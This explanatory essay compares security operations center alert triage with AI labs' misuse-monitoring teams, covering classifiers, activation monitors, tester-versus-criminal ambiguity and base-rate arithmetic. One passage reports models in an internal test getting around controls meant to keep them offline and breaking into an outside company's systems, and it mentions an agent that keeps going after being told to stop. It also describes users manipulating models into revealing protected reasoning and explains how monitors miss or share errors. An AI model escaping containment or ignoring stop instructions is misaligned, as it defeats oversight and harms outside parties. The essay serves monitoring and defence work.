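# What security operations centers teach about monitoring deployed language model misuse

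## What a security operations center does and what an AI lab's misuse team does

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computer systems for attacks, investigates warnings from its tools, and starts the response when an attack is real. Governments and security contractors were the first to use the name. Many large companies now run their own SOC, and others pay an outside firm to monitor their systems. Some centers are staffed around the clock and others only during office hours.

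AI labs have built teams with a similar job. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its team Safeguards. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a group named Intelligence and Investigations does much of this work. Here, "misuse team" means any group at a lab that detects and acts on harmful use of its models. These teams look for fraud, hacking, covert propaganda, weapons work and violence among hundreds of millions of users, nearly all of whom are doing nothing wrong.

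SOC staff have had decades to learn which ways of sorting and investigating warnings work and which fail. How much of that experience the labs can use depends on the details of both jobs. Following a single warning through each job shows most of those details.

### One alert in a SOC

Suppose a bookkeeper at a company in Leeds logs in to her email at nine in the morning. Forty minutes later, someone logs in with her password from Singapore. Each login is an event, the term for any recorded activity, such as a file download or a connection between two machines. The mail server logs both logins, and the company's laptops, firewalls and databases log their own events. A central security information and event management (SIEM) system collects all these logs, converts them to a common format, stores them and lets an analyst search them together.

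The SIEM also runs detection rules over the logs as they arrive. One common rule compares the location of each login with that of the previous one and fires if nobody could have traveled between them in the time. Here it fires and produces an alert, which is a notice from a detector that one or more events may be harmful. The login may still be harmless, because the bookkeeper could be in Leeds using a VPN, a service that sends her traffic through another country and makes her appear to be there.

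A first-tier analyst takes the alert from the queue and has a few minutes to decide whether to close it, investigate it or escalate it. This step is called triage. The analyst checks whether the Singapore address belongs to a VPN that the company uses and whether the same rule has fired for this employee before. Analysts usually find an innocent explanation and close the alert. This time the analyst finds none and escalates the alert to the second tier.

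Second-tier analysts have more experience and more time. The one who gets this alert searches the SIEM for all activity from the Singapore address in the past month and finds logins to two other employees' accounts. The analyst also finds a new setting in the bookkeeper's mailbox that forwards every message containing the word "invoice" to an outside address. The analyst calls the bookkeeper, who says she has never been to Singapore and did not create the setting. The alert is now an incident, meaning activity that review has confirmed is harmful or breaks the rules.

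The responders then end the open sessions, reset three passwords, delete the forwarding setting, and ask the finance department whether anyone has paid a forged invoice. They follow a playbook, a written procedure for this type of incident, and SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software carries out some of the steps. It can look up who owns an address and attach the answer to the alert before an analyst opens it, or lock an account without waiting for a person. A growing number of SOCs also use AI agents for part of the triage and investigation.

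The last step is tuning. An engineer goes through the month's alerts, sees that many false alarms came from a single VPN exit in Amsterdam, and adds an exception for it. The engineer also writes a new rule to flag mailboxes that start forwarding invoices.

Two numbers describe how well a detector does, and tuning is largely a matter of trading one against the other. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. Recall is the share of harmful activity that raises an alert. Say that in one month the company records 50,000 logins, of which an intruder made 20. The travel rule raises 40 alerts, each about one login, and 10 of them concern the intruder. Then:

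- precision = correct alerts ÷ all alerts = 10 ÷ 40 = 25%
- recall = harmful logins that raised an alert ÷ all harmful logins = 10 ÷ 20 = 50%

The engineer could loosen the rule so that it fires on any login from a city new to that employee. It might then catch 18 of the intruder's 20 logins but raise 600 alerts. Recall would rise to 90%, precision would drop to 3%, and analysts would open 582 false alarms.

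Precision is easier for a SOC to measure than recall. It can calculate precision from its own closed alerts, provided the analysts judged them correctly. To calculate recall, it has to know about the malicious logins that no rule caught, and it learns of those only when something else reveals them, such as a supplier asking why its invoice hasn't been paid.

### One flagged conversation at a lab

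Suppose a user asks Claude to write an email that appears to come from a bank and asks the reader to confirm a password. The lab began its work on this request long before the user typed it, by writing a usage policy. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the Safeguards team writes the policy, weighing physical, psychological, economic and societal harm as well as harm to individual autonomy, and asks outside specialists in subjects such as terrorism and child safety to probe it for gaps. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), people who break or circumvent the rules may lose access. The bookkeeper's company hardly needed a document to recognize a stranger in her mailbox as an incident, but a misuse team has to write down where harmful use begins before anyone can detect it.

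The next layer is the model's own training. Anthropic's Safeguards staff work with the people who fine-tune Claude so that it declines to create fraudulent content or malicious code. Claude will probably refuse a plain request for a bank scam email, and the user may stop there. But the user can also try again and claim that the email is for a staff training exercise. Companies do send their employees mock scam emails, and nothing in the request shows whether the user is telling the truth.

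Political posts raise the same difficulty, which Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, described in a talk published in June (OpenAI, 2026). A busy person may ask ChatGPT for a tweet supporting a candidate and post it under their own name, while a foreign government operative may ask for nearly the same tweet and post it from a fake American account. Refusing all requests for political tweets would be overkill.

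Once the request gets through, a classifier reads it. A classifier is a model that scores text or activity for signs of a given kind of harm. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, some with special instructions and some with extra training. Several run at once during the conversation, each checking for a different harm. One detector works more like traditional antivirus software, comparing digital fingerprints of uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material.

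When a classifier detects an apparent attempt at spam or malware, Anthropic's system can steer the answer by adding a warning to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the answer. OpenAI has similar options. SC Media reported that it may block the output or route the prompt to a safer or less capable model. The system card for OpenAI's GPT Live voice models describes a system that can interrupt the response, play a spoken safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the call.

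All of this happens during the conversation, usually before any person has looked at it. The nearest counterpart in a company's defenses is the intrusion prevention system, which blocks suspicious traffic automatically, so analysts only read about it afterwards. Work like a SOC analyst's begins later, with offline review.

At that point the lab can look at more than one exchange. Forty emails in a week, written in the names of eleven different banks, are much less ambiguous than one. Anthropic looks for such patterns with a method it calls hierarchical summarization, in which a system summarizes each interaction and then analyzes the summaries together for account-level problems. Anthropic applies the method to possible hacking and to sessions in which Claude operates a computer, and says it reveals behavior that might appear to break the rules only in aggregate.

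OpenAI also relies on review after the fact. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets different safeguards for research, employee use and public release. For public release, according to the Japanese news summary 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI has safeguards that block requests immediately, and it also uses AI agents and human checks to search for users involved in hacking, biological weapons work or the copying of its models. The company sees an advantage in later investigation because it can gather evidence across several accounts.

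Tobias Peyerl, who leads a team in OpenAI's investigations group, described the process in more detail in OpenAI's *Building the Future of AI* (2026). Tools that need little compute first scan a wide range of material. They include classifiers and embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Other tools then group what the first ones have found, and reasoning models, which need more compute, grade the results against a list of risks. Finally, a person decides whether to investigate, keep watching or drop the matter. Like SOC tiers, this process puts little effort into checking each item at first and much more into the few that remain. At OpenAI, however, models do much of the work that first-tier analysts traditionally did by hand.

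If the reviewers conclude that the bank emails are a scam, the lab acts on the account. Anthropic gives warnings and, in severe cases, closes the account. It can also remove a single capability. Its tests before the release of Claude's computer-use tool showed that the tool could help people produce and spread spam, so it added an option to disable the tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. OpenAI weighs severity, repeat behavior and its legal obligations, according to SC Media. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* adds that trained staff with limited access to user data assess flagged accounts in context. Some labs have written frameworks for responding to incidents that go well beyond closing accounts.

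A few accounts lead to a threat-intelligence investigation. Threat intelligence is knowledge about particular attackers and their methods. Anthropic's investigators compare an account's activity with typical patterns of use, check their findings against outside reports and code repositories, and monitor hacker forums. OpenAI's Albert Zhang described a typical result in the talk with Nimmo. A cluster of ChatGPT accounts was producing posts in which supposed Americans complained that data centers had driven up electricity prices. Many real Americans were making the same complaint, so the posts themselves proved nothing. The people behind the accounts gave the operation away by writing to ChatGPT in Chinese, working during Beijing business hours, and using the model to edit reports which suggested that their employer was working for provincial governments in China. Nimmo told OpenAI's audience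 that his team's job is to "catch the stuff that the other systems have not caught."

Misuse teams use what investigators learn to improve the earlier layers, much as a SOC engineer rewrites a rule. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it used the findings from each operation to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with authorities and other companies. It warns that it picked the cases because they were notable or new, so they are a poor guide to ordinary misuse.

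This way of working predates the current teams and tools. In *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, written for the British government around the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, Anthropic said that it tracked users who broke its rules and used thresholds, which it kept refining, to trigger automatic actions and reviews. Staff queued human reviews by priority to audit the automated systems and decide edge cases. A SOC manager would recognize nearly all of these terms, but shared vocabulary is weak evidence that the methods work equally well in both places. Neither that document nor Anthropic's longer 2025 description includes the number of alerts the classifiers raise or the share that reviewers confirm.

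### Misuse, misbehaving models and break-ins

The bank scammer is a person misusing a model. Two other kinds of problem are easy to confuse with misuse, partly because the same tools can detect them.

Sometimes the model itself acts against the intentions of the people it works for. CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* mentions an everyday form, an agent that keeps going after its user has told it to stop. The most extreme form is what OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls loss of control, the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, 日本時事新聞 reported. No outside user had asked them to. EconoTimes' *OpenAI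 tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that the incident showed isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI monitors its own internal agents through a separate system, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes each layer of it, from probes of a model's internal activity to a human response.

The lab's own SOC handles attacks on the lab's systems, such as tricking an engineer into revealing a password to steal a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, leaves organizational security out of its report on safeguards for advanced models. It does group misuse and misbehaving models together to some extent, because automated checks of a model's inputs and outputs can help against both.

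The two jobs overlap in practice. A criminal who uses Claude to break into a hospital's network is a misuse case at Anthropic and an intrusion at the hospital, where a different team sees different traces of him. Copying a model is harder to classify. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described operators who had manipulated its models into revealing protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task, which can help others reproduce the model's abilities. The lab was the victim, but the operators sent requests to a model, as every customer does, without breaking encryption or compromising a database. Anthropic lists illicit distillation among its seven areas of misuse, next to fraud and hacking. That seems right, because the evidence is in the use of the model, and the misuse team reads that evidence.

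The comparison with SOCs concerns misuse, in which a person with harmful aims uses a model that the lab has made available. Misbehaving models and break-ins at the lab raise separate questions about who or what the adversary is and which controls can stop it.

### What SOC practice depends on

The bookkeeper's case went smoothly partly because the analysts were skilled and partly because the company was in a favorable position.

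The security operations center owned the systems it was watching, so it could decide what the mail server recorded. It also knew who the bookkeeper was and where she worked, and the analyst could phone her. A first-tier analyst with only a few minutes for each alert relies on that knowledge constantly, because recognizing most innocent explanations requires knowing what is normal for a particular employee or machine.

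The company had also kept its logs, so the second-tier analyst could search a month of old records and find the two other stolen accounts. Those records had looked harmless when the servers wrote them. If the company had deleted its logs each night, the analyst would have had only a single login to investigate.

Afterwards the company could find out what had happened. The bookkeeper said that the login was not hers, anyone could see the forwarding setting, and the finance department could check for forged invoices. Evidence like this lets the company confirm that an alert was an incident. It also lets the engineer see which alerts were right, which is necessary for calculating precision and judging whether a rule change has improved it.

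Finally, it could contain the damage. The intruder worked through accounts that the company controlled, so resetting three passwords shut him out. The company could not have stopped a payment already on its way to a criminal's bank as easily, which is one reason SOCs care so much about speed.

From this follows an argument about what the labs can borrow.

The practices of a security operations center work when the defender owns the systems it watches, can keep the logs, can learn afterwards what happened, and can contain the damage.

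Premise 2: Different practices depend on different conditions. Searching old records requires logs; tuning requires knowledge of which alerts were right.

Premise 3: When a condition is missing, the practices that depend on it don't work unless something else takes its place.

A practice carries over from a security operations center to an AI lab's misuse team to the extent that the lab meets the conditions the practice depends on.

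A security engineer would object that no real SOC meets every condition in the first premise. Companies rent much of their computing from cloud providers and see only the logs those providers offer. They delete old records because storage costs money. Some alerts are never explained, and stolen data can't be taken back. The objection is fair. SOCs meet these conditions to different degrees, which is why the conclusion is stated as a matter of extent. A lab should be compared with a working SOC, including its gaps, rather than an ideal one.

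The third premise allows for substitutes, and labs have means that a SOC lacks. When Anthropic's detection systems flag harmful answers, the Safeguards team can work with the people who train the model to change how it responds, whereas no SOC can retrain the employees of every company that an intruder might try next. A lab may therefore still be able to adopt a SOC practice when a condition for it is missing, but whoever proposes adopting it must name what will replace that condition.

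The argument also has to be made separately for each practice, because different practices have different requirements. A lab that could not contain any of the damage its users do could still tune its classifiers well, as long as it learned which alerts were correct. But if it could close any account within seconds and never learned whether the users had meant harm, it could not tell whether its detectors were improving.

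## What an alert can and cannot show

An alert shows only that a rule or a classifier fired, not whether anyone was doing harm. Security staff distinguish four possible answers to that question, though in the bookkeeper's case there seemed to be only two, an intruder or a VPN.

In a successful attack, the attacker breaks into a system or damages it. In a failed attempt, a real attacker does neither, as when a server locks out a program that is guessing passwords. A benign trigger is an alert on activity that the detector recognized correctly but that someone had a legitimate reason to carry out. A detector error is an alert on harmless activity that the detector misidentified.

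### Two studies of SOC alerts

Academics had long assumed that false positives plagued SOCs, but practitioners in one earlier set of interviews did not consider them a major problem. To investigate, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centers in Britain, Bulgaria and India for *99% False Positives*. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. The figure in the title was not measured. It comes from one interviewee, who said "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and added that the team still had to look at them.

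The interviews largely explained the contradiction. An incident responder at the Bulgarian center said that many alarms came from "benign triggers," in which the condition matches perfectly but the circumstances are completely legitimate. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java is right every time it fires, but many companies run those versions and have decided to keep using them. Practitioners might call such alarms false positives without thinking the tool was at fault.

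Another analyst had a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also the database command for deleting a table, so every sale triggered an alert for SQL injection, an attack that sends unauthorized commands to a database through a website. This looks more like a detector error, since the rule exists to find database commands and there was none. A better rule could distinguish the furniture from the command. Rewriting the Java rule wouldn't help, because the old Java is really there, and only someone who knows the company can say that it doesn't matter.

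The researchers recruited through senior managers they could reach, mostly at security firms, so the seven centers are not a representative sample. The interviews also could not establish how many alerts had each cause. Yang, Chen and colleagues counted them in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), working with the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. They obtained 115 million alerts that its network monitor raised between 2018 and 2022, and sorted the 14.4 million from the last 20 months by cause.

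| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

The researchers identified successful attacks from the SOC's own forensic reports. There were only three in this period, and one of them produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. To identify failed attempts, the researchers used a system that automatically blocks traffic matching high-confidence attack patterns, and removed the harmless traffic it had also blocked. Two of the center's analysts helped them identify benign triggers, one category of alert at a time. The table has no row for detector errors, so any that occurred are among the unknown alerts, along with any attacks, attempts and benign triggers that nobody could identify.

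The benign share depends on which alerts are counted. About 2.6 million of those alerts were notices that the monitor's own logging had failed, which no analyst would mistake for an attack. Without them, benign triggers make up about 31% of the rest. The center is also unusual in that parts of its network are open to researchers around the world, so a bank's SOC would probably see a different mix of alerts.

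Still, the details show that recognizing a benign trigger can depend on having a record of who is running tests. Nearly a fifth of all the alerts, 2.7 million, came from outside firms that the center had hired to test its defenses, and the researchers could identify them by the firms' known addresses. The most persistent apparent attacker on the network, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system but had not documented, so even within one organization its alerts could look like an attack.

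### The same four meanings at a lab

A misuse team's alerts can have any of these meanings. An alert is a detector error if the classifier flagged a programmer's question about killing a process as a threat of violence. A request for a mock bank email is a benign trigger if it comes from a company that really wants to train its staff.

Failed attempts are more useful to a lab's misuse team than to a SOC. At the Illinois center, 96.7% of the blocked attempts were network scans or closely related activity, and about three quarters of the addresses behind blocked attempts were active on only one day. A SOC loses little by ignoring most blocked attempts. When a model refuses a harmful request, the lab knows which account sent it, and the person behind the account may rephrase the request and try again. But a plan can also fail after the model has helped, such as when the scam email lands in a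 spam folder or the malware doesn't run. The lab usually can't distinguish that kind of failure from a success.

An alert for known child sexual abuse material doesn't need to show what the uploader planned to do next, because the harm lies in the content. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company sent 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse, between January and June 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from antivirus-style matching of uploads against known abuse material. Somebody has already examined each known file and established what it is, but a match can't show whether the account's owner or an intruder uploaded it.

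Another 2,018 reports came from a classifier for material that is not yet on any list, where errors are more likely. Only 193 reports concerned other conduct, including grooming, trafficking and imminent risk to a child. (Anthropic does not explain the remaining 254.) Recognizing grooming means judging a person's intentions from a conversation, and the low number may reflect that difficulty as much as the rarity of grooming.

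### A tester and a criminal with the same request

Suppose a user asks a model to list the servers that a freight company in Rotterdam exposes to the internet, check them for a recently published flaw, and write code that uses the flaw to get in. The user says the company hired them to test its defenses. Companies do pay for this work, called penetration testing, in which a tester does what an intruder would do, but with the owner's consent, and then gives the owner a report. The user's claim could therefore be true, but a criminal could send the same request word for word.

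Anthropic's description of the safeguards on its Fable 5 model sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Penetration testing falls under high-risk dual use because, on this account, whether it is lawful or harmful depends on who is doing the work and under what authorization. The company could not establish either from a chat, so it chose to block such requests on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust. It also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, in what it calls a safety margin. Counting every block as detected misuse would therefore include benign requests that the company knew it would block.

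Testers and criminals overlap in practice. In one operation that Anthropic disrupted in 2026, a Russian-speaking extortionist ran an open-source penetration-testing platform against companies' live systems. Another attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, even a payment from the target would not prove that a hacker was acting in its interest.

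Better evidence would be the contract, the user's identity, the target, and what the user does next. A lab can see part of each.

A contract names the systems, the dates and the person who agreed to the test. The chat can't prove that a contract exists, but the lab can ask for evidence beforehand. Under rules updated on October 6, 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the safeguards for approved security professionals. An in-house red team, which attacks its own organization's systems to find weaknesses, must confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorizes each test in advance. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation needs, among other things, a redacted statement of work, a test report or a client reference from the past year. An established firm can qualify with an accreditation alone, but needs separate approval for the service it sells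 to clients. These checks are good evidence that an applicant tests networks for a living, but they don't establish that the freight company agreed to this test, because the lab approves organizations and services and doesn't review each job.

Identity is easier to check, because individual applicants to the verification program show a government photo ID and organizations give a business registration number. But someone who steals a customer's API key, the code that lets software use an account, appears to the lab as that customer. Anthropic found a French-speaking hacktivist who had run a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, which mixed the campaign's traffic with that of the keys' owners. Members of the program must replace their keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key is useful.

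The target is often visible because the user has to give the model an address to scan. A public registry may show that the address belongs to the freight company, but not whether the company consented. A pattern of targets can reveal more. The Russian-speaking extortionist attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, and a testing firm would be unlikely to work on that schedule.

The user's later actions would best show whether they are a security tester or a criminal. A tester stops after proving that the system can be breached and writes a report, while a criminal copies the customer database. The lab may see this happen if the model is running commands as the user's agent and the lab keeps the records, but it sees nothing more if the user takes the code and runs it on another machine.

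When the scan arrived, the freight company's own SOC could find the tester's address on a list the security manager had circulated and close the alert in about a minute. The lab sees the same test from the sending side and has no such list.

### Reading the model's activations

A detector can also use a language model's activations, the large sets of numbers the model computes as it processes text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind that the company Reflection AI built for its model Beam. The monitor is a small classifier, with about 350,000 adjustable parameters, that takes the activations as input and updates a harm score at every token (a word or piece of a word). Because it reuses work the model has already done, it needs much less compute than a second language model would need to process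 all the text.

The researchers trained the monitor on more than a million labeled passages, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation, and tested it on 6,282 conversations in which the model worked as an agent. They set the threshold so that the monitor would flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a separate validation set. The monitor found 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model reading the text, found 72.7%. With a stricter limit of 1%, the monitor found 65.0% and Kimi K3 found 27.7%.

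Most of that lead comes from locating harm within a conversation. When the question was only whether a conversation contained any harm, the results at the 5% setting were 94.1% for the activation monitor and 92.6% for Kimi K3. On a separate set of single requests, the text monitors did better than the activation monitor when the researchers allowed few false alarms. Location matters a great deal to a lab that wants to interrupt an agent halfway through a job, but less to a misuse team deciding which accounts to review the next day. The activation monitor also flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless programming sessions. Because so few sessions involve misuse, even that low rate could make false alarms a large share of all alerts.

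None of these figures measures how well the monitor separates lawful testers from criminals. Alfano and colleagues treated purely defensive work, such as writing patches, as always harmless, and techniques such as stealing credentials as always harmful. They counted penetration testing and network scanning as harmful only when the purpose was offensive or malicious. A language model labeled each passage by reading the conversation up to that point and answering a fixed series of policy questions. It had no contract to check and no way to find out what happened to the target. The instructions for the text monitors include the line "Exercise framing is not a blanket exception," so a user can't clear a request by calling it a test.

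The 93.1% therefore measures agreement with a careful reader of the conversation, and that reader made mistakes. When the researchers looked at passages that the monitor had flagged but the judge had labeled harmless, many seemed harmful. The judge was seldom undecided, leaving fewer than one in a thousand of the test set's requests and responses unlabeled. The researchers in Illinois, even with help from two of the SOC's analysts, could not explain almost a quarter of the alerts. The judge had the easier task of deciding what the text suggested under a written policy.

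More training data would not close this gap. A model computes its activations from the text it receives and produces, so if the lawful tester and the criminal have identical conversations, the monitor gets identical numbers. The monitor can help when the criminal's conversation differs, and criminals do reveal things by mistake. In one synthetic conversation, a user described a job as routine offboarding and then asked the model to overwrite a billing ledger with random bytes so that nobody could recover it. The activation monitor flagged the request and Kimi K3 did not. But someone who was really retiring an old server might ask for much the same thing, so a lab that received this request in practice would still have to find out whose ledger it was.

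### What happens outside the chat

A SOC can often find out what happened by examining the machine. At 3:42 one morning in November 2021, an intruder got into a database server at the Illinois center. No alert fired until two minutes later, when the server began scanning hundreds of outside machines. An analyst cut the server off at 7:11, and about an hour later the SOC confirmed that a file the intruder had downloaded was malicious. In December the staff restored an image of the server for forensic work on the break-in, which was caused by a database username with no password.

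Yang and colleagues then searched the year's connection logs for the intruder's address. About a month before the break-in, it had scanned the network on five different days and raised five alerts. Each alert had looked like one more failed attempt among millions, and their importance became clear only after the break-in.

SOCs don't always get this far. The center wrote 227 reports on successful attacks over 20 years. Its analysts identified the method of entry in 78% of them and the starting time in only 54%. The more recent investigations with usable dates lasted 53 days on average. Of the eleven successful attacks in the years the alert data cover, four set off no relevant network alert, and the SOC learned of two of those from the account holders. But the evidence was usually on machines the center controlled, so its analysts could examine it.

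A misuse team has no server to restore, and it can't easily ask anyone what happened. The SOC analyst could phone the bookkeeper, who was the likely victim and had no reason to lie. The lab can question only the account holder, who is the suspect. An outsourced SOC, which monitors other companies' networks for a fee, is closer to the lab's position. Analysts at such firms told Alahmadi and colleagues that customers often withheld the logs or network diagrams needed to judge an alarm. But when a server went quiet, one firm could still ask the customer whether anyone had changed it. The freight company in Rotterdam isn't the lab's customer and probably doesn't know the conversation took place.

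Anthropic's cases suggest that labs do sometimes learn what actually happened. A tip from the investigators of the All Eyes on Wagner project led the company to a Russian-speaking user in Bangui who was producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The investigators also independently confirmed the identities of people in the network. In another case, a French advertising agency had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles. The articles were public, so Anthropic could check their reach, and it could see little engagement from real readers. When hackers let Claude run an intrusion, the lab may see the stolen records pass through the session. Anthropic could report that the hacktivist with the stolen keys had got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.

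These confirmations are real, and agents will probably make them more common, but they leave gaps. Hackers claimed that they could remotely control chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, and Anthropic reported this only as their claim. It also could not confirm which clients had paid for the fake news. For influence operations in general, it says its visibility ends once an operation goes live, after which it relies on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies.

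Outside evidence is also more likely to confirm misuse than legitimate use. Victims complain and journalists investigate when the harm is large enough to notice, but people rarely write to a lab to report that a penetration test was lawful. A banned tester can appeal, but may have only their original explanation to offer. A misuse team can therefore collect confirmed attacks and still not know how many of its other alerts were benign triggers, or how many criminals it let go because their explanations sounded plausible.

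## Why most alerts about rare misuse are false

If harm is rare enough, a detector can be right about 99.9% of harmless conversations and still be wrong about 99% of the conversations it flags. Even if a lab could find out the truth about every alert, most alerts would still be false, because harmless conversations so greatly outnumber harmful ones.

### The base-rate argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the standard statement of the problem for computer security. It introduces the problem with a disease that 1 person in 10,000 has and a test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, though they probably expect the worst. In a population of a million, 99 of the 100 sick people test positive, but so do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy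 people. The base-rate fallacy is forgetting how rare the disease is when interpreting a positive result. In monitoring, the base rate is the share of all activity that is harmful.

The same reasoning gives the precision of any detector. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless activity that raises an alert. Out of N conversations, bN are harmful, and the detector flags rbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are harmless, and it flags f(1 − b)N of those. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts cancels N:

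precision = rb ÷ (rb + f(1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of an alert given harm into the probability of harm given an alert. When harm is rare, 1 − b is nearly 1, so the ratio of true alerts to false ones is close to rb ÷ f. Because recall, r, can't exceed 1, most alerts are false when f is much larger than b, even if the detector catches every case of harm.

Axelsson applied the rule to an imaginary office network with a couple of dozen users. He assumed that it produced a million log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each of which left traces in ten records, so the base rate was 2 in 100,000. If the detector caught everything and wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless records, 66% of its alerts would be correct. Lowering recall to 70% would only reduce that to 58%. But with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would be about 2% even if the detector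 never missed an intrusion. He concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. His inputs were guesses, but the conclusion holds for a wide range of other guesses.

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that trigger an alert, which is different from the share of alerts that are false. The SOC worker who said that 99% of the team's alarms were false was describing the share of false alerts. That share could be 99% even with a detector that flags only 1 in every 1,000 harmless events.

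### A hundred million conversations a day

The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. A lab's users hold 100 million conversations a day, and 1 in 100,000 of them, or 1,000 a day, involves serious misuse. The lab's classifier flags 95% of the conversations that involve serious misuse and 0.1% of those that don't.

- true alerts = 1,000 × 95% = 950
- false alerts = 99,999,000 × 0.1% ≈ 100,000
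- precision = 950 ÷ 100,950 ≈ 0.9%

At five minutes each, reading all the alerts takes about 8,400 hours a day. That would require more than a thousand people working eight-hour shifts without a break, and each would find, on average, less than one case of misuse per shift.

Now the lab adds a second check, which runs only on the alerts from the first. It keeps 90% of the true alerts and dismisses 99% of the false ones.

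| | After the first check | After the second check |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts per day | 950 | 855 |
| False alerts per day | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 46% |
| Review time per day | about 8,400 hours | about 155 hours |
| Recall | 95% | 85.5% |

Twenty people could now do the work. The second check has lower recall than the first, and its 1% false-alarm rate would produce far too many false alerts if it ran on all traffic. It works because the first check has already raised the base rate of misuse from 1 in 100,000 among all conversations to about 1 in 106 among its alerts.

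Using the two checks together misses 145 serious cases a day, compared with 50 for the first check alone. Whether the extra misses are acceptable depends on the harm. A lab might accept them for scam emails, where the same person is likely to come back the next day, but not for requests about how to culture a pathogen.

Missed cases are also hard to find by reading unflagged conversations, because only about one in two million is serious misuse after the first check. An unflagged conversation is almost certainly harmless, but that was true before the classifier ran. Because serious misuse is so rare, its base rate is also hard to measure. Staff reading conversations at random would have to read about 100,000 to expect one serious case, which would take another 8,300 hours at five minutes each. The base rate of 1 in 100,000 is therefore the least certain number in the example, and a real lab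 may have only a rough idea of its own.

### When both checks make the same mistakes

The calculation also assumes that the two checks err independently, meaning the second is no more likely to misclassify a conversation that the first got wrong than any other. This assumption matters far more for false alarms than for recall.

Suppose the lab has measured the second check on ordinary traffic, where it catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. The first check misses 5% of misuse, so between 85% and 90% of misuse is flagged by both, depending on how much their misses overlap. The 85.5% in the example is therefore off by at most 4.5 percentage points.

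The number of false alerts left after the second check depends heavily on how often both checks wrongly flag the same harmless conversations. The first check wrongly flags 0.1% of such conversations and the second wrongly flags 1%, so the second check's mistakes could include all of the first's. It would then clear nothing, and reviewers would still face 100,000 false alerts. If it clears 80% of the false alerts instead of 99%, about 20,000 remain, precision is 4%, and review takes about 1,740 hours a day.

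The two checks will probably share some false alarms, because the conversations that reach the second check come disproportionately from toxicology students, thriller writers and penetration testers, whose requests look harmful to almost any reader. Benign triggers are the hardest of these to clear, because the text may not contain the fact that would show they are harmless.

Some evidence from a neighboring field suggests that detectors can share the same mistakes. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested several detectors designed to flag when an attacker has taken over an AI agent. Three of them flagged "hard negatives," non-attacks that are easy to mistake for attacks, more often than ordinary harmless sessions. Detectors that share this weakness would be poor checks on each other. The paper also concludes that a precision figure means little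 unless its source states which harmless cases were used to calculate it.

A lab can reduce the overlap by building the two checks differently. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic system that combines a probe, which reads the model's activations, with a separate language model that reads the text. The two seemed to pick up complementary signals, and combining them gave stronger protection than using either alone. That result is about catching attacks, so it makes it more plausible that the two checks also err independently on harmless conversations but doesn't measure whether they do. To measure that, the lab would have to test the second check on the first check's false alarms, not on general traffic.

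### What the labs have published

Cunningham and colleagues tested classifiers meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They ran the system in shadow mode, scoring real traffic without acting on the scores, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. The previous version's rate was 0.38%, but Anthropic has described that figure as an increase in refusals, so the two may not be exactly comparable.

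The 0.05% figure is the share of all traffic that the system flags, including any real attempts to build weapons. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that when misuse is rare, nearly all flagged traffic is harmless, so the flag rate is almost the same as the false-alarm rate. Labs can therefore set a threshold from harmless traffic alone, without knowing how common misuse is.

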